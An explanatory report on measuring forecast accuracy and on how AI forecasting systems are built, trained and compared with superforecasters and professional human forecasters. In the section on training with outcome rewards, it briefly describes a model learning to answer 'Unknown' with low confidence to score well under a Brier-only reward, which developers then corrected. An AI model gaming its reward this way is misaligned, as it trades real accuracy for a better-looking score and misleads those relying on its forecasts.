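# How Advanced AI Changes Forecasting, and What That Means for Planning Around AI Take-off

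## What makes one forecast better than another?

Forecasting means saying in advance what will happen, or how likely it is. Meteorologists, investors, intelligence analysts and bookmakers have long done it for a living. AI forecasters (AI systems that answer questions about future events with probabilities or ranges) now do it too, on almost any subject a person can put into words. To tell whether an AI forecaster is good, or whether one person forecasts better than another, you need forecasts precise enough to score and a method for scoring them.

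Most everyday forecasts use vague words instead of numbers, which can mislead the people relying on them. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff whether a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs was feasible. The chiefs put the odds of success at roughly 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", and Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the story to argue for numbers. Vague words also make it harder to show that a forecaster was wrong. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*), and a forecaster can always add that the event nearly happened or will happen yet.

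A probability forecast uses a number instead of a phrase to say how likely something is. The question must be precise too, so a good one comes with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed beforehand for what counts as a yes, by what date and on whose evidence. People could reasonably disagree about the answer to "Will there be more unrest in the Philippines?" In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger instead ask whether ACLED, a database of political violence, will show more riots there in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the preceding year.

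### The Brier score

The usual score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 1. (Brier counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure. Some later work keeps that 0-to-2 scale; the scores below are all on the 0-to-1 scale.)

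*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposes a score that forecasters cannot expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs. If you believe rain has probability p but report q, your expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Your report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p, so reporting a probability higher or lower than you believe worsens your expected score. Brier criticises forecasters who report only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

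Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Forecaster A says 30% every day. A misses by 0.7 on the three wet days and by 0.3 on the seven dry ones, so A's score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Forecaster B says 60% on five days, three of them wet, and 0% on the other five, all dry. B's score is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.12.

Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. When A says 30%, it rains 30% of the time, and when B says 60%, it rains 60% of the time. But A knows only how often it rains overall, while B can tell which days are more likely to be rainy, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day.

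A third forecaster, C, picks out the same five risky days as B but is overconfident and says 90% instead of 60%. C scores 0.165, which is worse than B but better than A. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that explain these differences. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes the score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

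| Forecaster | Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all ten days | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% on five days, 0% on five | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 |
| C | 90% on B's five days, 0% on five | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.165 |

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so it is the same for everyone who faces the same questions. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution (unrelated to resolution criteria) measures how far the event's frequency in each of the forecaster's groups of cases differs from its overall frequency. It rained on 60% of B's risky days and on none of the safe ones, against 30% overall, so B's resolution is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty. It is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often the event then happened,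 so zero is best. On half the days, C said 90% where 60% was right, which adds a penalty of 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045.

C's fault is easier to correct than A's. Anyone who notices that events C gives a 90% chance happen 60% of the time can adjust the forecasts and get B's score. The Weather Bureau forecasters whom Brier checked were a bit like C. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. No such adjustment helps A. Zhu and Ebert explain that, in general, statistical adjustment can improve reliability but cannot add resolution. To add resolution, the forecaster has to know more about the individual cases.

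The uncertainty term is also why a score means little on its own. A score of 0.12 is decent in the example, but in a desert town where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who said 1% every day would score about 0.01. Comparing forecasters' scores is fair only if they answered the same questions or if the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

The uncertainty term isn't a lower limit on the score either. B removed 0.09 of the 0.21, and the table doesn't show whether a better forecaster could have removed the rest. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) uses the term irreducible uncertainty for what remains when a forecaster has all the available information. Scores alone can't show how large it is, but some cases illustrate it. A question from September 2011 asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation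 in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Good forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate of such events, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone.

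### Superforecasters

That question comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made forecasting skill a serious subject. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics and published the results in 2005. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) sums up the experts as barely better than dart-throwing chimps. People tend to forget that Tetlock and colleagues later qualified this result by noting that the experts had not had much reason to try hard. Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part, so there were no public winners or losers.

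Starting in 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a tournament in which five research groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The project randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy, though the training took only about 45 minutes.

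After the first year, the project put its top 2%, sixty people, into five elite teams. These were the superforecasters, a word that now covers anyone with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. They did not slip back towards the average in year two, as would be expected if luck had put them on top. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that on questions open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.125 in the first week, against 0.23 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, they averaged 0.035, against 0.13. Much of their advantage was in resolution, meaning that, like B, they were better at telling the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

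It is harder to say how much of this was talent. The superforecasters also revised far more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question while independent forecasters made 1.4, and they could argue with each other. Tetlock and colleagues list as an open question how well the same people would have done without being called superforecasters. Harford explains how accurate superforecasters are using ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with them. The typical superforecaster does about as well there as someone who gives 68.9% to events that all happen and 31.1% to events that never do. This is much better than chance but far from perfect.

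### Noise, crowds and markets

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three things that affect a forecaster's score. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Information is whatever the forecaster knows that is relevant to the outcome, and noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

Their example is a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and you give the chance of two heads. If you know nothing about the tosses, you should say 25%, and your Brier score will average about 0.19. If you learn the first toss, you say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and your average falls to 0.125. But if someone tells you the result of an unrelated toss and you mistake it for the first one, you still say 0% or 50%, and your average rises to 0.25, which is worse than if you had been told nothing.

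Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament data and found that training, teamwork and elite teams all improved accuracy mostly by reducing noise. This was true even of the training, which the project had designed to remove bias.

Crowds also forecast well because combining forecasts reduces noise. Aggregation combines several forecasts into one, for example by taking the mean or the median, so that random errors in different directions partly cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

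Averaging forecasts can waste information, though. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and two experts each see it land heads once. Each expert should now put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they watched different flips, there are two heads as evidence and the right combined forecast is 3/4, which no average can produce because it is higher than either expert's forecast.

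Forecasters therefore often "extremize", which means pushing the average away from 50%. Baron and colleagues replace an average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a at 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%. They give two reasons why averages tend to be too close to 50%. Someone whose true estimate is 99% has much more room to err downwards than upwards, which lowers the mean. And sensible people give less extreme estimates because they know they are missing information, some of which others in the crowd have. The Good Judgment Project credited its extremizing algorithm with a further 35% improvement over plain averaging. However, the right amount of extremizing depends on the crowd. It makes forecasts worse when forecasters share most of their evidence or are already overconfident, and Baron and colleagues found cases where the best correction was to move the average towards 50%.

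A prediction market combines opinions by letting people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 30 cents and you think the event has a 40% chance, you expect to make 10 cents by buying, and your buying nudges the price up. You can therefore read the price, roughly, as the market's probability. Unlike a simple poll, a market gives people who know more a reason to bet more. In the tournament, markets and teams improved accuracy by about the same amount. Money also gives traders a reason to look for gaps between a question's wording and its obvious meaning.

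### Better can also mean faster, cheaper or wider

A forecast can improve by becoming faster or cheaper to produce, even if it is no more accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the probability at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

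Nobody will know before 2040 how good these answers were, and one question would be weak evidence anyway. In general, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are probably about as accurate as superforecasters. AI's advantage in speed and cost is much clearer. Alexander thinks a human panel would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, estimates that half an hour of AI research can replace a week of his own.

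Forecasting methods also differ in the range of questions they let people ask. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that a single probability is often not much help to someone making a decision, because they need to compare many possible courses of action and convening experts on each one is usually impractical. Accuracy, speed, cost and range can vary independently, so a system could answer a thousand questions overnight for very little money and still get most of them wrong.

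### Take-off

Take-off is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster, largely because AI does the research. Until now, people have chosen most of the experiments, written most of the code and judged the results, and the supply of skilled people has helped set the pace. In a take-off, AI systems do most of that work and produce better systems, which then do the next round. A burst of progress that came only from buying more computer chips would not count. The definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up is or how long it lasts. If AI research ran at ten times its earlier pace, the field would make twenty years of progress at the old rate in the two years it took to draft and pass a law.

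Forecasting and AI take-off may affect each other. AI systems make better forecasts as they improve, and better forecasts may speed up AI research, because choosing an experiment means predicting which one will be useful. Faster research would produce better AI forecasters sooner, but it would also make the world change more each year, leaving it less like the past that forecasters rely on. Whether people end up seeing further ahead or less far depends on how strong each effect is.

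## How does an AI system produce a forecast?

Most AI forecasters have two parts. One is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The other is a scaffold, the software that makes the model search for news, repeat its forecast and combine the results. The model needs the scaffold partly because its own knowledge stops at a cutoff date, often many months before anyone asks the question.

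A scaffold can be very simple. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, enters dozens of its own bots, which give different models the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot searches the internet and adds a summary of the news to the prompt, along with the question, its background, the resolution criteria and today's date. The model then writes down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. The prompt also includes a reminder to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model finishes by giving a probability. The bot repeats the forecast five times and submits a combined answer.

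More elaborate systems do the same things with more steps. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) traces, step by step, one of five runs of an AI forecaster on a question from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. President Trump had ordered the US government to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America, and the question was whether the reference website WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before 1 July.

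### From the question to the evidence

The resolution criteria determine which evidence matters. Here the legal status of the new name mattered much less than how the website WorldAtlas makes its maps. Useful sub-questions would be whether other map publishers had switched, and whether WorldAtlas draws its own maps or embeds someone else's. Mistakes at this stage can cause large forecasting errors. In a May 2026 synthesis of its own analyses and other people's research, Metaculus reports that bots often mistake an open question for one that has already resolved, and submit a near-certain forecast.

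The system next searches for information. Older systems wrote a few queries in advance and pasted the results into the prompt. Newer ones let the model read each result before choosing the next query, an approach called agentic search. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and compares the two approaches. On ForecastBench questions, the Brier score was 0.123 with no search, 0.117 with three queries written in advance, and 0.114 with agentic search. With a weaker search provider, writing the queries in advance was hardly better than not searching.

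Search mattered far more on live questions. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days of the forecasts, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it, which is worse than always saying 50%.

GreeneiBot2, which won the Metaculus bot tournament in spring 2026, runs several kinds of research in parallel. According to its maker, the system queries a news service, two "deep research" tools and a general web search. It also takes screenshots of the web pages linked in the resolution criteria, which on the WorldAtlas question would have meant looking at the map. Metaculus passes on this description but does not vouch for it as an explanation of the win.

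### Updating step by step

Murphy's system makes the model keep a short record containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model rewrites the record after each search or page visit, for up to ten steps.

In the run that Murphy traces, the system's estimate started at 50%. The first search found that fewer than 1% of attempts to rename places succeed, and the system used this base rate (how often similar things have happened before) to lower its estimate to 5%. But these attempts were a poor comparison, because most didn't have a presidential order behind them. At the next step the system found the order, along with evidence that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its estimate to 65%. After several inconclusive searches, it found that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand. It reasoned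 that sites like this take one to three years to update and submitted 28%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

To test whether the record helps, Murphy compared the system with a version that just accumulated search results. On prediction-market questions, where the system also sees the current market price, the record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's results from the equivalent of a Brier score of about 0.045 to about 0.025. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash improved almost as much. GPT-5.4 didn't improve, and Murphy doesn't know why.

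This kind of updating only loosely resembles Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of yes by how much more likely the evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. Murphy also tried applying the rule explicitly. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be in either case, and a formula did the updating. On 80 questions, where lower scores are better, the starting probabilities scored 0.136, the formula about 0.117, and the model's informal updates 0.088. The formula did worse than the informal updates even though Murphy chose the setting that gave it the best score on those same questions. One difficulty is that search results overlap, so treating five articles about the same announcement as five separate pieces of evidence moves the forecast much too far.

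### Combining several forecasts

The five runs on WorldAtlas gave very different forecasts because their searches found different evidence. Their average was 57%, a worse forecast than the 28% from the run described above, but nobody could have known beforehand which run to trust.

Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors. If one run forecasts 100% and another forecasts 0%, their scores average 0.5 whatever happens, while their average, 50%, scores 0.25. For the AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.118 to 0.114, and that most of the benefit came from the first five.

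When the researchers gave a model all ten forecasts and asked it to weigh them up, it relied too heavily on outliers and scored worse than the plain average. They did better than the average, with a score of 0.1125, by using a "supervisor" that looks for disagreements between the runs, searches for facts that could settle them, and replaces the average only when it has high confidence in the change. This advantage may not carry over to other systems, because Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary tests on other ForecastBench questions and it did worse than averaging.

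Mixing different models can remove errors that repeated runs of one model share. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 post by the forecasting company Mantic, looks for the best combination of five forecasts and finds that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro add little to each other because their forecasts are similar. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace because it was fairly accurate and often differed from the rest. But adding weaker forecasters eventually makes the combination less accurate. When Metaculus combined the bots from its spring tournament in order of rank, teams of two to ten did about equally well and larger teams did worse.

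Some systems also use human forecasts. Cassi, which was among the top AI systems on ForecastBench in April 2026, runs searches, uses other tools and combines several forecasts. According to Murphy, its prompt includes the crowd's current estimate when the question comes from a prediction market. Including this estimate is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it makes it harder to tell how much the AI system contributes. On one set of market questions, the market price alone scored 0.096, the AIA Forecaster without the price scored 0.085, and the two together scored 0.075.

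### Recalibrating and capping

Language models often hedge. Alur and colleagues observe that a model may say 60% where the evidence supports 85%, and suspect that the training that makes chatbots agreeable to people is the cause. A scaffold can correct this with Platt scaling, which works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The formula pushes forecasts away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards 50% if a is below 1. The term b moves every forecast up or down, which helps if a system's forecasts are too high on average. For example, suppose a is 1.5 and b is 0. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives 2.079, which is odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. When b is 0, this is the same formula that Baron and colleagues used to extremize a crowd's average forecast.

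Developers can fit a and b to past forecasts or choose them in advance. The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, which improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the values on a different set of questions improved it less, to 0.1104. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from early 2025, scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

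Platt scaling helps only if the model's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Murphy found no clear overall benefit with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method also worsens any forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%. On the WorldAtlas question, where the answer was no, the AIA Forecaster's setting would have raised the average forecast from 57% to 62%.

Many systems finish by capping extreme forecasts, which limits the damage if the system has misread the question. Murphy's system never submits anything below 2% or above 98%. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 2% gains about 2 points if the event doesn't happen and loses about 300 if it does.

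### Training a model on outcomes

The methods described so far can work with a model that wasn't trained specifically to forecast. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of real events. The model makes several forecasts on the same question, each forecast is scored with a scoring rule once the outcome is known, and training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely in future. The reward is often the negative of the Brier score.

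Training a model to forecast would be very slow if developers had to wait for each event to happen. Most therefore use past events that occurred after the model's cutoff date, so that the model hasn't learned the outcomes, and try to keep later news out of the prompt. One exception is *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains a system on open questions and gives the reward after they resolve.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. After 10,000 training questions, its Brier score on 1,265 later questions improved from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 computer-generated questions and combining seven runs brought the score to 0.190. That beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202, but was still well behind Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151.

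The standard training method also made the model severely overconfident. For example, the model gave a probability of exactly zero to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. This happened because the method rescales the rewards so that they have the same spread on every question. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 100% scores 0.01 better than a forecast of 90% the nine times in ten that the event happens, and 0.19 worse the one time it doesn't, so 90% is the better forecast on average. After rescaling, each small gain counts as much as the large loss, so training favors the 100% forecast because it scores better nine times in ten.

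Without the rescaling, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39% to 8%. But the model began to mix Chinese into its English and write gibberish, so the developers had to add penalties for that.

The company behind that work, Lightning Rod Labs, later automated more of the process. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The predictor is given only news from before a set date, and the resolver uses later news to determine what happened, without access to the forecasts. Training on 5,120 of these questions improved the Brier score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions written by people, and halved its calibration error. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239, and a model seven times larger scored 0.211. However, the untrained model was barely better than always saying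 50%, which scores 0.25.

Mantic started with a stronger system. Its scaffold researches the question, has the model sketch several scenarios for when the event might happen, and uses them to calculate the chance that it happens before the deadline. Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions using Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab. On a Metaculus scale where always saying 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Without the research and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never scored as high as the untrained model that had both.

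Training a model to forecast requires care with both the questions and the reward. *Curating the Future*, which describes training on questions generated from daily news, reports that training on them unfiltered made the model worse. An earlier version of the same work, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), used questions that ask for a name or a place instead of yes or no. If the reward depends only on the Brier score, a model can do reasonably well on hard questions by answering "Unknown" with low confidence, so it learns little about which guesses are right. Adding a reward for correct answers cut these replies to about 4%.

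In these projects the training changed how a model turned evidence into a probability, while something else usually collected the evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, published in October, train both at once. Their model chooses its own searches and forecasts each event on several dates, seeing only the news available on each date. They divide its shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from giving the wrong probability for the evidence it had. Training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another, and tests that swapped the evidence between the trained and untrained models showed progress on both gaps. (These scores are on the 0-to-2 scale and cover questions with several possible answers, so they can't be compared with the others here. On the first set, giving every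 answer an equal chance would score 0.771.)

### Which parts matter most?

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The best available models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly six to twelve months of model progress. The estimate is for the best scaffolds, picked after the results were in, and a typical one would help less.

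Simple bots used to do well when paired with a strong model. One of Metaculus's own finished first in the early 2025 tournament, and another came second in the next one. In spring 2026 the best of these simple bots came 18th out of 173. A likely reason is that competitors no longer differed much in their choice of model. In a survey after the fall tournament, 34 of 39 bot makers said they used one of the most capable models available, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses such a model.

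The surveys are less helpful for deciding which parts of a scaffold to build. The table shows the correlation between some practices and tournament scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |

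Metaculus tested 33 features in the spring survey, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Combining several forecasts correlated slightly with worse scores, and extremizing correlated with them more strongly. This is weak evidence against either practice, since bots differ in many ways at once. The experiments on the AIA Forecaster are more informative because they changed one part at a time. Agentic search improved the Brier score by 0.009, Platt scaling by 0.006, averaging by 0.004 and the supervisor by about 0.002.

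The surveys provide some evidence that putting effort into research helps. Bots that checked similar questions or markets did better in both seasons, and bots that read full web pages did better in spring. The choice of search service seems to matter less. Metaculus compared several over three seasons and found that none was consistently best.

More computation may help too. In fall 2025, prize winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. The top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, while the lower-ranked half of the winners spent about $0.50. In spring, however, Metaculus found that scores were only weakly linked to the number of calls or the cost. Murphy's system takes one to eight minutes per question, and running it five times on each of 400 questions cost about $250, or about 60 cents per question.

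## How accurate are AI forecasters compared with the best humans?

On questions that resolve within a few months and have clear resolution criteria, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The strongest evidence comes from live tests, in which people and AI systems forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, ForecastBench, and Metaculus runs two, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup.

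### ForecastBench

About every two weeks, the Institute gives AI systems 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates with figures from sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative and are often about one-off events.

The human forecasts are much older. On 21 July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, and the Institute still uses the median of their forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 57 of the 90 market questions in that set had resolved by August 2026.

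Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market price implied 70%, a forecaster said 80%, and the event happened. The market scores 0.09 and the forecaster scores 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them, allowing for how well each forecaster does on other questions.

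The leaderboard then adds the average difficulty back to these scores and converts them to a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In tests for a difference in accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. All four values are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference real. But p-values can also be high because there were too few questions to detect a difference, so these results don't prove that the systems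 are as accurate as the superforecasters. Values around 0.15 are compatible with a modest human lead.

AI systems had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. This was less surprising, because looking up figures and calculating base rates helps on those questions. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions and ranks systems after about ten days. The main leaderboard ranks them only after 50 days, but the Institute considers the early rankings fairly robust and expected many of these systems to stay ahead on dataset questions.

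The announcement's more striking result was that Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which had been harder for AI. It was the first named AI system to do so, though one anonymous entry was also ahead of them. The lead was small. In August, Dominus found that Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the index for market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. The Institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

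### FutureEval

Metaculus recruits human forecasters each season, so their forecasts are never out of date. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Ten of Metaculus's hand-picked forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

Metaculus then compared a team of ten bots with the ten Pros as a team. It combined each team's forecasts in the same way, using the median for yes-or-no questions. For the bot team, it chose the ten that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer. If it had chosen them using the 99 questions in the comparison, the team would have included some bots that had merely been lucky on those questions.

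The result is a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question it is:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 80% to an event that then happened and the bots gave it 65%, the bots score about −21.

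| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros in the first year. In mid-2025 their score against the Pros was −20.03, which means they gave the actual outcome roughly 82% as much probability as the Pros did. Metaculus put the p-value for the Pros' lead that season at 0.00001. By spring 2026 the bots gave the actual outcome about 99% as much probability as the Pros did. The confidence intervals for those two seasons don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

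*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the Pros led by only 0.26 points per question in the summer (p = 0.935). The further narrowing since spring could easily be chance (p = 0.784). Judging by the p-values, the summer result is less precise than the spring one, so either side could really be ahead by several points.

In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, which is how the two teams can be nearly level overall.

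Individual Pros also remain ahead of most individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Metaculus considers these rankings less reliable than the team comparison because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast about fifty questions, such as who will win the next election in Nepal. In spring 2026, two people came first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, late in the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, then the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533. AI systems held five of the top ten places, though the standings were not final.

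The Cup is much weaker evidence than FutureEval. It has so few questions that one or two surprises can decide who wins, and Scott Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that people and AI were realistically tied. Although de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition match, these results helped change his mind. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

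### Is the comparison fair to the humans?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, published a rebuttal, *Not So Fast*, about a week after the ForecastBench announcement. *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The Institute agrees that its statistical link between the AI and human scores becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results by early December.

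FutureEval largely answers this objection, because the Pros and the bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited FutureEval to support its own position, noting that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin. That was true of the results available in July. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result about six weeks later.

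Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. FutureEval doesn't settle this, because its "teams" are forecasts that Metaculus combined afterwards. A group of superforecasters who argued with each other for weeks might still beat the best AI systems.

In another way, ForecastBench is harder on the AI systems. It compares each one with the median of a group of people, and a median removes much of the noise in individual forecasts. The spring FutureEval results show how much this can matter. Against the combined Pros, the best single bot scored −4.51, while the team of ten scored −1.25. So the answer depends partly on whether you compare individuals or groups. One good Pro will probably beat one good bot, but ten bots are about as good as ten Pros. (That holds only for the best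 ten. A team of all 274 entrants in the summer season scored −12.08.)

The choice of questions is also disputed. The Institute values market questions because they often require judgment about novel events, but its examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment considers these effectively dataset questions, unlike the problems its clients bring, which have little data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which many forecasters said that AI does well on weather, sports and finance but struggles with geopolitics. FutureEval's results weakly support this view. In spring, the bot team beat the Pros on numerical questions (+3.47) but lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). However, there were only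 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench includes the market price in its market questions, so a system could do quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Many systems also enter, and with enough entries, one will eventually rank first by luck.

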